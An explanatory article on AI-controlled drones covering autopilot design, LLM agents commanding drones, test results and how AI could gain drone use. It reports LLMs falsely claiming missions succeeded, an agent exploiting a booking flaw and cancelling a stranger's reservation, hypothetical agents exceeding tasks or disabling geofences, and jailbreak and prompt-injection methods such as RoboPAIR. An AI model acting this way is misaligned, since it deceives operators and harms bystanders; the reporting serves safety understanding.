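# AI-controlled drones: how AI systems could act through them, and how they are governed

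## What does it mean for an AI system to control a drone?

An AI-controlled drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, with AI software doing some of the piloting. How much the software does varies widely. On a racing drone, it may only steer through a known course at high speed. With other drones, the software reads a request typed in ordinary English, chooses a destination and sends the aircraft there. Farmers, surveyors, film crews, rescue services and armies all use drones. Drones could follow a route drawn on a map long before people connected chatbots to them.

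More recently, large language models (LLMs), general-purpose AI models trained mainly on text, have become able to write and operate drone software. An AI agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A drone is AI-directed if an agent at least partly chooses its destination or task. Aviation law focuses instead on the operator, the person or organisation legally responsible for the flights, and the remote pilot, the person who controls or supervises a particular flight. The two need not be the same person.

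### From a typed request to the motors

PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the beginner's guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a drone's main parts. The airframe carries motors, a battery and a small computer called the flight controller. This computer and its software make up the autopilot. The autopilot needs at least a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer to track the aircraft's motion. To fly a route by itself, it also needs a satellite positioning receiver or some substitute. A radio link connects it to a ground control station, usually a program on a laptop or tablet, where a person can plan a flight on a map and watch its progress. A mobile or satellite internet connection can serve the same purpose over longer distances. Some drones also carry a second, more general computer for heavy software such as computer vision. So an AI program can run on the flight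 controller, on this companion computer, or on any machine in the world with a connection to the drone.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, software designed to let almost any LLM command a drone. When a user types "photograph the north field" into a connected chat program, the LLM receives the instruction along with descriptions of 98 functions. It replies with text and a request to run one of those functions, such as takeoff. The LLM has no direct connection to the drone. The chat program passes the function request to a server, which checks it against a set of rules, including a geofence (a software boundary that the drone is meant not to cross). The server either rejects the request or translates it into MAVLink, the message standard that most open-source drones use for commands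 and status reports.

A MAVLink command consists of an identifying code and up to seven numbers. MAVLink's *Command Protocol* requires the autopilot to acknowledge each command, and the sender repeats the command if no acknowledgement arrives. A reply of "accepted" means that the command is valid and the autopilot will attempt it, so the drone may still be on the ground after a take-off command is accepted. People flying a drone can see this, unlike an LLM reading text. Ramos Silva and Burke gave their system a function for waiting and monitoring because, without one, a model will send commands to take off and fly to a distant point one right after the other, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height.

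After that the work is arithmetic. The autopilot runs a set of nested control loops, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* lays out: an outer loop deals with position, and the innermost deals with how fast the aircraft is rotating. To move forward a quadcopter has to lean forward, so an error in position ends up as a target angle of lean. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*, from the other main open-source autopilot, describes the next steps. The software compares the target angle with the actual one and sets a rotation rate roughly in proportion to the gap:

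$$\omega_{\text{target}} = k\,(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{actual}})$$

A second controller compares the target rotation rate with the measured rate and calculates a correction from the size of the error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. A mixing step then divides the correction among the motors. Sometimes the motors cannot deliver the full thrust and the full correction together. A quadcopter cannot roll hard at full throttle, for example, because rolling requires some motors to turn more slowly than others. Electronic speed controllers convert the resulting signals into power for the motors.

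ArduPilot repeats all this 400 times a second on a common flight controller board. If an LLM takes three seconds to reply, the autopilot makes 1,200 of these updates in the meantime, so the delay doesn't affect the drone's balance. This division of labour makes it possible for something as slow as an LLM to command an aircraft. If the commands stop, the autopilot still has failsafes, which are actions it takes by itself when something goes wrong. PX4, for example, can land, hold position or fly back to a chosen point when the battery runs low, the link drops or the drone crosses its geofence.

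### Four places for the AI

In the oldest of the current arrangements, the drone carries a narrow AI, a model trained for one job. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. One neural network finds the racing gates in the camera image. Another, with only three layers of 64 artificial neurons, flies the drone. It runs on the flight controller at 500 updates a second and sends commands straight to the motors, so it replaces the inner loops described above. The team trained it in simulation with reinforcement learning, a method in which the software tries many actions and keeps those that earn a numerical reward. The designers wrote the reward and supplied the map of the gates. The drone came third in a race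 among four AI drones at the same event because it had no means of avoiding collisions. The University of Zurich's earlier racing drone, Swift, was narrower still. A change in lighting was enough to degrade its performance, according to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026). Neither drone could be asked to do a different job, such as inspecting a roof.

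DroneServer, which has commanded both real and simulated quadcopters, is an example of an LLM commanding drones from the cloud. The model runs in a data centre, so it can be large without adding weight to the aircraft. The drawbacks are delay and dependence on a link. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study of military drones by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, judges the most capable models too slow for many fast-moving tasks and points out that an enemy can jam the link. For long flights, however, Ramos Silva and Burke reduce this dependence by having the server load the whole route onto the autopilot, which then flies it while the model only monitors. The flight would continue even if the model were then cut off.

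An LLM that runs on board the drone doesn't depend on a communications link, so neither a jammer nor a company hosting the model can interrupt it in mid-flight. Weight and power are the obstacles. Of the 22 earlier LLM-and-drone systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, only one ran its model on the flying aircraft. They also cite a design for on-board use in which a mid-sized model produced five or six tokens (word fragments) a second while drawing up to 220 watts. At that speed, a 50-token reply takes eight to ten seconds. Smaller models do fit, and Krishnan and Ting write that a drone in 2026 can host a model that handles both images and language. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* tested models directly in the control loop and found that small open ones navigated well but failed to keep to the required command format and to stop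 when they should. If present trends in hardware and model efficiency hold, GovAI expects it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones. This estimate doesn't cover how well those models would fly.

Finally, the AI can write the control software and then have no role in running it. This is more common than one might expect from the phrase "AI-controlled drone". In 12 of those 22 systems, the model produced a program, a mission file or an interpretation of the request once and had no further part in the flight.

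In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) went further and had LLMs write an entire ground control station. Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, divides a drone's software into three levels. The lowest is the firmware that keeps the aircraft balanced, which he compares to breathing. The highest is software that navigates and avoids obstacles in pursuit of a broad goal. The ground station is the level between them, which shows the drone on a map and turns a click into an order to take off, land or fly somewhere. The models wrote only the ground station. The firmware was ArduPilot, about a million lines of human-written code, which Burke thought was well beyond what a model could produce in the summer of 2025.

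The work took about 100 hours of Burke's time, much of it spent waiting for replies, and produced roughly 10,000 lines of code, none of them written by a person. When something broke, he pasted the error message into the chat instead of looking for the bug himself. The first model he tried reached its conversation limit before the program was ready to fly, and later ones lost track of how a change in one file affected the others. The models also went beyond his requests. After a handful of prompts, the first one offered to add a return-to-home function and a geofence, and the models later produced a heads-up display he had not asked for. Burke roughly estimates from course credits that a similar hand-written system, built over four years mostly by his students, took about 2,000 hours, twenty times as long. Some of the time saved probably comes from his having done it before.

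Burke tested the resulting code on a drone weighing under 250 grams, over a large field with no people in it. He set a geofence and kept a hand-held radio controller as a backup. In one test the map did not update, and in another the drone failed to take off. The finished version took off, flew to a point on the map and returned, and nobody touched the backup controller in the last flights. Burke says he did not solve the problem of how to test code that no human has read.

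During those flights, a person pressed every button. AI wrote all of the ground station software but did not choose any destinations, so the drone was not AI-directed in the sense given above. AI-written software can make more of the decisions. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, AI models wrote programs meant to take a drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph and follow them. The finished program chooses the path, so the model influences the flight only through code it has already written, and anyone who wants to know why the drone made a particular turn has to read that code.

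### What "autonomous" does and does not mean

In PX4, "autonomous" describes any flight mode that needs no input from a pilot, such as flying home on a low battery. Many people would call that automatic flight, because the software follows steps that someone fixed in advance. They would reserve "autonomous" for software that works out some of the steps as conditions change. European Union law instead bases the distinction on whether the remote pilot can intervene.

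None of these meanings implies that the drone has goals of its own. TechRadar's *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away* describes trials in Alabama of an Airbus cargo helicopter that met a newly imposed no-fly zone in flight and calculated a way round it. An Airbus director reasonably said that the aircraft "had to autonomously make decisions" about its route, but a human operator had supplied the flight plan, so the software chose only how to reach a destination it had been given. Similarly, the Delft racer flew faster than the champions, but on a course of gates that people had set up.

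LLM agents complicate this. Krishnan and Ting observe that operators can now give goals in plain language as well as waypoints, and a goal leaves far more unsaid than a list of coordinates. Someone who asks an agent to "check the wheat for disease" has not said how high to fly, whether to take a second look at a yellow patch, or where the wheat ends. The agent has to fill those gaps with smaller aims that nobody stated. Whether or not it wants anything in the human sense, the practical question is whether the aim a flight serves can be traced to someone's instruction, and to whose.

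### Whose aim the flight serves

Suppose a farmer's AI agent sends a drone over her wheat every week to look for disease. One morning the drone leaves the field and hovers over the neighbour's yard with its camera running.

She may have told the agent to do this because she is in a dispute with the neighbour and wants pictures. In that case, a person is directing the AI, and the AI is as much her tool as the drone is.

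If instead she asked only where the disease was coming from, and the agent followed the trail upwind, the agent exceeded its task. She set the aim but never agreed to this way of pursuing it.

An outsider may also have redirected the AI. Agents read things as they work, such as weather pages, messages and whatever is in the camera's view, and an attacker may have planted an instruction there for the model to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker could also have used a stolen password to the farmer's account.

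The remaining possibility is that the agent is collecting pictures of the yard for a purpose that neither the farmer nor any intruder gave it, perhaps because its training left it prone to gathering information it doesn't need for any task.

A neighbour watching from the lane sees the drone do the same thing in each case. The cases differ in the instructions, the logs and the model, and these differences affect who is to blame and what would have prevented the flight. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is exceeding its task or pursuing a separate aim. An agent that switches off its geofence to finish the inspection is still working for the farmer, however alarming she finds it. If it leaves the geofence off afterwards, and nothing in her request explains why, it is much less clear whether it is still working for her.

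Plain mistakes fall outside all four cases. In the test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a model flew a drone at a wall because it mistook the wall for a doorway. It was still trying to do what the testers had asked.

Some protections work even if no one knows which case applies. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the LLM as an "untrusted commander" and check every command at the server, regardless of what prompted it. A geofence along the lane would keep the farmer's drone out of the yard in all four cases, as long as whoever or whatever is giving the orders cannot remove it. Their system therefore makes removing a geofence a separate function from setting one, with its own permission level. The geofence protects less well against the farmer, who could grant that permission herself.

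## How well can general-purpose AI models fly drones?

Current LLMs can usually get a drone into the air, send it to a point and bring it back when asked in ordinary English. They do much worse when they must keep track of a long flight, and they respond far too slowly to race. Most of the evidence comes from Ramos Silva and Burke, who ran more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 scored trials with real aircraft through their own system, DroneServer. Nobody outside the team has audited or repeated the work. AI agents using a Claude model wrote much of the code, ran the trials and drafted parts of the paper, and other Claude models were among those tested. The pair disclose all this and say they checked the results against flight records rather than the agents' own reports.

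### How the model gets its controls

Without a common standard, each pairing of a model with a type of drone needs its own connecting software, so eleven models and two autopilots could require 22 separate programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, removes most of that work. It is a standard format for software to list its functions so that any AI application that follows the standard can use them. DroneServer lists its flight functions once, and every model can use the same list.

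Suppose a user asks for a drone to climb to 20 metres, hover and land. A program called the host runs the exchange between the model and DroneServer. It first asks DroneServer for a list of its functions, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. It then converts the list to the format used by the model's provider and sends it to the model with the user's request. The list is about 22,000 tokens long, and the host resends it at every step. This would be expensive without the discount providers offer for repeated text.

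The model responds with a call to the take-off function, with the height set to 20 metres, and DroneServer checks the request and passes it to the autopilot. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates the next request. Reading the altitude would be a sensible next step. Throughout the flight, the drone streams its position and condition to DroneServer, which stores recent readings for the model to look up. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the host reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

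On a real quadcopter, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took off, hovered and landed in ten function calls and 26 seconds. In the main simulated trials, the models' typical time to decide on the next step ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds. The function call itself added 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

### What the models managed in simulation

The main comparison covered eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting xAI's Grok 4.20 twice because it was tested with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model attempted eight missions five times on ArduPilot and five times on PX4, the autopilot software that flew the simulated aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke excluded 17 trials spoiled by technical faults or cut-offs and scored the remaining 863. They judged success from independent recordings of what the aircraft did and gave no credit for a model's own claim of success.

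The missions were short. In one, the drone had to fly 60 metres north and land. In another, it flew a square with 60-metre sides, and the model had to check that the drone had reached each corner before moving on. In others, the model had to hover, fly out and use the autopilot's return function, or load a three-point route onto the autopilot and watch it run. One mission only required changing an autopilot setting and then changing it back. The last two were safety tests, which a model could pass by refusing a dangerous order. No aircraft left the permitted area in any of the geofence trials.

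On the missions that were not safety tests, eight of the eleven models completed between 90 and 100 per cent of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off came last on both, with 76 per cent on ArduPilot and 60 per cent on PX4. Results on the two autopilots differed most in the route-loading mission, which three models failed every time on PX4. The paper's abstract calls the missions outside the safety tests the "six flying missions", although the one about the autopilot setting needs no flying.

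These percentages are better for grouping the models roughly than for ranking them. With five trials, a model with a perfect score could still have a true success rate as low as 57 per cent, according to the study's method for calculating margins of error. The researchers also changed four scoring rules or test conditions after some flights had taken place, all in ways that could only help the models. The change with the largest effect was to count a drone as having arrived when it was within 20 metres of its target instead of 15, which reduced the overall failure rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

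A more important comparison is with a script Ramos Silva and Burke wrote, which used the same functions in a fixed order, without AI. It completed all eight missions it could run. The LLM therefore makes the drone less reliable for flights that someone can specify in advance, but it lets the user ask for things that nobody has programmed.

In one test, the models were connected to Google Maps as well as DroneServer and asked to find the nearest suitable hospital, one or two kilometres away, fly a drone there and bring it back. They succeeded in 37 of 51 scored trials. In a separate test of models from other companies, GLM-4.7-Flash reached the hospital and then drew a new geofence around it, so DroneServer refused every command that would have taken the drone home. The model reported that it had abandoned the mission.

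In ordinary missions where DroneServer rejected at least one request or a function failed, models still finished the job 69 per cent of the time on ArduPilot and 53 per cent on PX4. Four models recovered every time on ArduPilot, while neither version of Grok 4.20 ever did.

### Ten successes with real drones

The real flights took place inside a netted outdoor cage about six metres across. The server limited the drones to a height of three metres and a speed of two metres a second, and a human safety pilot held a radio controller that could override everything else. The models had to take off, hover, roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move exactly one metre that way and land. Ramos Silva and Burke had not used this task in the simulations.

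Models from five providers each completed the die-rolling task on an ArduPilot drone and on a PX4 drone. The ten pairings of model and drone took twenty attempts in total, with between one and four for each pairing. The wording of the task stayed the same, but the operator adjusted the other instructions during the day. One version, for example, included a warning that the PX4 drone would switch its motors off if it did not take off within ten seconds of being readied for flight. The result shows that all five models could do the task with some help from a person who was learning what went wrong, which is weaker than ten first-time successes.

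A sixth model, DeepSeek v4-pro, took five attempts. In one, the drone sank to the ground by itself because heat was affecting its altitude sensor. The model's command to move was correct, but DroneServer rejected it because it arrived 0.67 seconds after the drone landed.

That sensor fault is also a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence. The drone's barometer had warmed up next to other electronics, and the rush of air at take-off cooled it. The autopilot interpreted the change as a climb and descended to correct it, while every altitude reading stayed steady. Neither the server's checks nor the model flying the drone could detect this. Another AI agent, analysing the flight data on site, traced the fault by comparing the sensor's temperature with the altitude error, and the human pilot then confirmed it in test flights. In this case, an LLM may be better suited to diagnosing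 faults than to flying, since the agent had time to compare records and did not have to answer within a second.

### Waiting without a clock

The hovering mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds. Every model passed in all 110 trials, but only because the scoring didn't include duration. Ramos Silva and Burke measured duration separately and found that the drone hovered for between eight and twelve seconds in only 26 trials. The shortest hover lasted 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7.

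The models had trouble hovering for ten seconds because they had neither a clock nor a function for waiting. They could let time pass only by making more requests, so the length of a hover depended on how many times a model checked the drone and how long each check took. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite typically hovered for 1.9 seconds and Claude Opus 5 for 18.1 seconds. In nine trials, a model wrote that it would wait ten seconds but issued the command to end the wait in the same message, so no waiting was possible.

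With better instructions, an LLM can be relied on to wait for a minimum time, but not to act by a deadline. In five flights with real drones, the team told models to keep checking the readings until enough time had passed. All five held for at least the time requested, though one stayed up for 41 seconds when the request was for five seconds. In two other flights, the models were given a deadline and missed it, because a single decision and the command that followed took longer than the instructions allowed. The team plans to add a timestamp to every reading and a proper waiting function, which should deal with the hovering problem. The speed of the model's decisions would still limit how quickly it could react.

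### Why long flights failed

The study's longest flight, ordered by an ordinary script, lasted 37.8 minutes and covered about 4.8 kilometres. During the flight, Ramos Silva and Burke deliberately destroyed the script and left it disconnected for four minutes. The drone still completed its route because DroneServer had loaded the route onto the autopilot and was tracking progress itself.

When LLMs supervised a separate survey flight, six of nine scored trials failed, with one attempt per model. This survey took a little over ten minutes, much less than the 37.8-minute flight, so endurance does not explain the difference. A fairer comparison is a scripted run of the same shorter survey, during which the team again destroyed the controlling program. The drone still visited every waypoint and returned home. The team raised the limits on the models' steps and spending for this mission, so those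 limits were not especially harsh. Without the increase, one of the three successes would have counted as a failure.

The paper attributes the trouble with multi-step missions to where the information was kept. The starting point, the remaining legs and the test for being finished existed only in the model's context window, the text it can read at each step. DroneServer tracked only one leg at a time, but some of its functions reported "mission complete" at the end of a leg, and the models treated the whole mission as finished.

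The fullest evidence on why models fail covers all 123 failures in the study's 1,037 scored trials. In the largest group, 20 trials, the model assumed a command was complete once it had been accepted, and sent the next one before the drone had arrived. In all 20, it ended by telling the user that the mission had succeeded. The function's description explained the difference between accepted and completed commands and told the model to check, but the researchers still consider themselves substantially at fault for these failures.

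Another 16 failures involved a defect in DroneServer, which accepted a route and reported that the mission had started, but did not fly it. In ten of those trials, the model repeated the server's false report that the mission was complete. The team corrected the report and flew the affected trials again, but some models still failed on PX4. Their drones climbed and then stayed above the launch point.

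Models reported success in 62 of the 123 failed trials. In 30 of these, they were repeating a message from DroneServer, while the other 32 false claims originated with the models. One model reported that its mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. Anyone who relies on a model's account of a flight will therefore sometimes believe that a drone is home when it is more than a kilometre away. In categories of failure where the error was plainly visible to the model, 18 trials produced no false claims, which suggests that better software around the model would fix some of the problem.

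As a remedy, Ramos Silva and Burke propose keeping the mission's state in the component that reports on it and consulting the LLM only when there is a decision to make. Their 37.8-minute flight shows that software can keep track of a mission this way, but not that an LLM can sensibly revise one in mid-flight, because the route didn't change once the flight had begun.

### A robot dog and an unfamiliar machine

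The models that used DroneServer relied on functions that people had already written. An experiment with a ground robot gives a better idea of what happens when a model has to work out the controls itself. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how, in August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams found it surprisingly hard to connect a computer to the robot and read its sensors, and the team without Claude succeeded only after the organisers gave it a hint. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, had failed at the same stage when it tried alone.

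In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

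The model did not retrieve the ball. Its program could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards home, but could not correct course well enough as the ball rolled away. The human teams had not managed to program the retrieval either, though people could do it by hand with the manufacturer's controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do so too with more time and supporting software, but this has not been tested.

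Anthropic was testing its own model against two small teams of novices on a single day, so the exact speed ratios deserve little weight. The change from failing to connect at all to finishing the preparatory work in minutes is stronger evidence. It suggests that an unfamiliar interface is becoming a minor obstacle for an AI agent that has permission to use a drone. It is weaker evidence about flight, because the model did not have to design the software that keeps the robot balanced. The rolling ball was difficult in a similar way to long drone missions, because the model had to notice what its last action had done and adjust the next one.

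### Racing drones are a different kind of AI

Narrow AI trained for flight is far better at this kind of rapid correction. In the April 2025 knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone's best time for two laps through eleven gates was 16.56 seconds. The fastest time by any of its three human opponents was 19.71 seconds, set in a different heat, according to the organisers' results reproduced by Bahnam and colleagues. None of the three has a recorded finishing time in the race against the drone. The drone has none in the final either, so that race is poor evidence of whether the drone or its opponent was faster.

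A human pilot has since beaten an AI drone in the same competition. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that the champion pilot MinChan Kim won narrowly in January 2026. The AI drone belonged to TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event at 12.03 seconds. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, the two sides had won four races each when the AI drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team said that Kim, unlike their drone, could recover from a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered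 racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is about the Delft drone's earlier victory, and its headline is now too strong, because the best pilots can still beat AI drones by making fewer serious mistakes, even though the drones can fly faster laps.

Bahnam and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and reliability. They trained several versions of the network that flies their drone, and the faster ones crashed more often. Their most reliable version took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. Hardware or development problems caused most of the failures.

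No LLM in the DroneServer trials could have flown this course, with its 1.5-metre-wide gates, by choosing each movement. At 100 km/h, a drone travels about 28 metres a second. The Delft network updates its motor commands 500 times a second, so the drone moves less than six centimetres between updates. The fastest LLM typically took 0.65 seconds to make a decision, and the drone would move 18 metres in that time. With the slowest LLM, it would move 85 metres, most of the length of the 100-metre hall.

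The racing systems reach this speed by giving up almost every other ability. The Delft drone had a map of the gates and used their known size and shape to work out where it was. A rival contest, the AI Grand Prix, does not tell teams exactly where the gates will be. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* follows a Czech team through the semi-final in California. Its drone looked for one gate, flew carefully through it and only then searched for the next. The team finished ninth out of fifteen and qualified for the final. A Kazakh team flew at full speed, and its drone hit the frame of the first gate.

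Researchers have also trained narrow AI to steer more directly from what the camera sees. The Delft software first estimates the drone's position, then passes that estimate to the network that flies the drone. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing system that turns camera images into flight commands without that separate step and does all its computing on board. Earlier systems of this type relied on computers outside the drone and did not race at champion level.

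The DroneServer results provide little evidence on whether an LLM could steer by sight, because the models worked from readings of position, speed, orientation and condition. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* tested small open models in the control loop, and they often failed to stop when they should. Stopping is also the kind of action where a delay of a second or two matters most.

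### The cost of carrying the model

Carrying the model on board frees the drone from its link to a data centre but uses up the battery. A simple example gives the scale. Assume that a drone has a 100 watt-hour battery, can use all of it, and draws a steady 200 watts while hovering. Its flight time is the energy in the battery divided by the total power it draws:

$$t = \frac{E}{P_{\text{hover}} + P_{\text{computer}}}$$

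A drone that draws 200 watts from a 100 watt-hour battery can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a computer that draws 220 watts, the peak figure for the onboard design that Ramos Silva and Burke cite, raises the total to 420 watts and cuts the flight time to about 14 minutes. At that design's speed of five or six tokens a second, the model could produce between 4,300 and 5,100 tokens before the battery ran out. The calculation underestimates flight time in one respect, because a computer draws less than its peak power when idle.

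This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the computer's weight. For an ideal rotor of fixed size, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. If the computer made the drone 20 per cent heavier, hovering would take about 263 watts instead of 200, and the flight time would drop again, to a little over 12 minutes. A drone that used a cloud model through a 5-watt radio would stay up for about 29 minutes, if the radio's weight were negligible.

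A smaller computer would shorten the flight much less. One drawing 20 watts would leave about 27 minutes of flight, before counting its weight, but it would have to run a smaller model. Ramos Silva and Burke tried several such models on a MacBook Air, with up to about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These took 14 to 35 seconds per decision, compared with about three seconds for the slowest cloud model in the main comparison. The two that reached the end of the full set of missions could manage the basic take-off, hover and landing and passed the geofence test, but failed all six multi-step missions. The laptop controlled only a simulated drone, so it did not share a battery with the motors.

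## How could an AI system gain the use of a drone?

An AI system could gain the use of a drone in several ways, which differ mainly in how many people have a chance to refuse. The most ordinary way is for the drone's owner to connect the system to it, as Ramos Silva and Burke did in their trials. An AI agent could also order a flight from a company, use software that launches drones from docking stations, or get a person to fly a drone for it. An attacker, either a person or another AI agent, could take over a drone or the model that controls it.

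### The operator connects an agent

An operator who wants an agent to fly a drone needs a model, software such as DroneServer, and a drone with a data link. The agent needs no money or identity of its own because it uses the operator's accounts. DroneServer accepts no connections from the public internet, and the operator runs the host program, so the operator can deny the agent use of the drone by withholding functions or shutting the host down. The company that supplies the model can also close the operator's account. DroneServer logs the commands, and the host has the conversation that led to them, so an investigator could compare what the user asked for with what the model did.

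These protections come from DroneServer, not from MCP, the standard it uses to list its functions. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of the Device Context Protocol, a rival to MCP designed for small electronic devices. In those tests, MCP's own format checks stopped none of 138 attempts by models to exceed their permissions and only 1 per cent of prompt injection attempts. The Device Context Protocol's stricter checks stopped all 138 and 78 per cent of the prompt injections. The devices were not aircraft, but an operator who connects a drone through MCP without adding checks can expect little protection.

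The agent's permissions may also grow over time. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested 15 models on five parts of the task of finding and following a person indoors, and compared the results with programs that people had written with the help of coding agents. In ten simulated runs of each part, the best models matched those programs at least once on four of the five parts. On average, even the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, matched them on only three. Anthropic points out that people once approved nearly every action of a coding agent and within months let such agents work with little intervention. It expects similar pressure to reduce human oversight of robots once models become reliable. If so, an agent that needed approval for every take-off in its first month may not need it a year later.

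### The agent orders a flight

An agent can decide where a drone goes without access to its controls. For example, if a survey company takes bookings through its website, an agent with its user's login and payment details could order photographs of a field. The company would supply the drone, plan the flight and remain the operator, but the drone would still be AI-directed because an agent chose its task. An agent could also cause a flight without knowing it, by ordering a parcel from a shop that delivers by drone.

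The company can turn down a job that looks unsafe or illegal, and the bank can refuse the payment. This would be one of the easier routes to trace, because the order, the payment and the company's flight records would lead to the account holder, but they might not show whether a person or an AI agent had placed the order.

AI agents already use ordinary booking systems, sometimes in ways their users did not ask for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man whose AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. A company that takes bookings for drone flights therefore needs to enforce its limits on its own server, where an agent cannot easily bypass them.

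### The agent works with drones in docks

A docking station shelters and charges a drone so that it can take off with nobody beside it. FlytBase makes software for managing fleets of docked drones and offers an interface that connects them to a customer's other business software. In February 2026 it announced a broader system called FlytBase One and ten AI agents called Verkos. The company's announcement, *FlytBase Expands into Unified Physical AI with FlytBase One* (Jhaveri, 2026), states that the agents can analyse live video and dispatch drones in response to outside events. DroneLife's *FlytBase Unveils FlytBase One Management System* (2026) describes the launch similarly. These are product claims, presented without test results.

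An agent would need only an account with permission to launch. It would not have to pay for each flight or find someone to carry the drone to a field, so fewer people would have a reason to question a flight. The fleet's manager could still limit the agent to raising alerts and leave launches to a person. FlytBase might be able to cut off a customer who uses its cloud service, but it would have less control over customers who buy the software to run on their own computers or on networks with no internet connection.

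An agent without an account in the fleet software could also influence a docked drone if it controls an alarm that can trigger a launch. For example, an agent that manages a warehouse's sensors might send a drone to the far fence by reporting movement there, even if nothing had moved. The fleet records would show an alarm and a normal response to it, so an investigator would need the sensor data to check whether the report was true.

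Jhaveri lists audit logs among the Verkos agents' outputs. Such a log would be useful if the platform also kept a separate record, but an agent should not be the only source of information about its own conduct, because the models using DroneServer often wrongly reported success.

### A person flies for the agent

An agent with money but no access to drone software could hire someone to fly a drone. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks such as deliveries and photography. A worker with a drone could take the photographs from the air. The site opened in February 2026, and its early reach was probably modest. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who looked for work there earned nothing.

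The agent might not need to pay anyone to fly the drone. If a farmer's agent recommends photographing the wheat from the neighbour's side of the fence, the farmer may pick up the controller and do it. Whether or not the person flying is paid, restrictions on the agent's software don't affect the flight, because a person is steering.

The agent does need a worker to agree to the particular flight, and the worker can look around and decide that it is a bad idea. This safeguard is weaker if the worker knows only where to take the picture. The client's messages may not disclose the picture's purpose or that the client is an AI agent. Still, the messages and payment would leave a trail, as buying a drone would, and the worker could tell investigators what happened.

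### Someone persuades the AI that controls the drone

An attacker who isn't permitted to use a drone may try to jailbreak a model that is. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model does something its training should make it refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested an automated method called RoboPAIR on three ground systems but no drones. The systems were Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model that produced driving plans from video clips; a wheeled Clearpath robot that used GPT-4o for planning; and a Unitree robot dog that used GPT-3.5.

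RoboPAIR uses one LLM to write requests to the robot's LLM. Two other LLMs score the reply, one for how well it meets the harmful aim and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. The first LLM receives the scores and has up to ten tries. The researchers attempted each of seven harmful actions five times on each system. Plain requests succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts on Dolphins, 1 of 35 on the wheeled robot and 3 of 35 on the robot dog. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on every system, although success on Dolphins meant only producing a dangerous plan, since no car moved.

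Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR needed days to reach this success rate. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of such attacks, says these methods need a lot of computation and significant access to the target model. Access is probably the bigger obstacle for anyone trying to gain the use of a drone. Robey and colleagues gave the robot dog orders through the manufacturer's phone app, so they could already make it walk. Jailbreaking overcame its refusals but did not give them this access.

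RoboPAIR would matter more where an AI agent is allowed to send requests to the model that controls a drone but not to choose every flight. An LLM wrote RoboPAIR's requests, so no person would have to write them.

A much simpler method worked almost as well on the robot dog. The researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning the harmful purpose, and succeeded in 34 of 35 attempts. The same problem would arise with a drone, because a model has no reason to refuse a request to fly ten metres north unless it knows what is there. The researchers also got the robot dog to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which was one of the functions its model could use. DroneServer guards against a similar mistake by having a separate permission level for removing a geofence.

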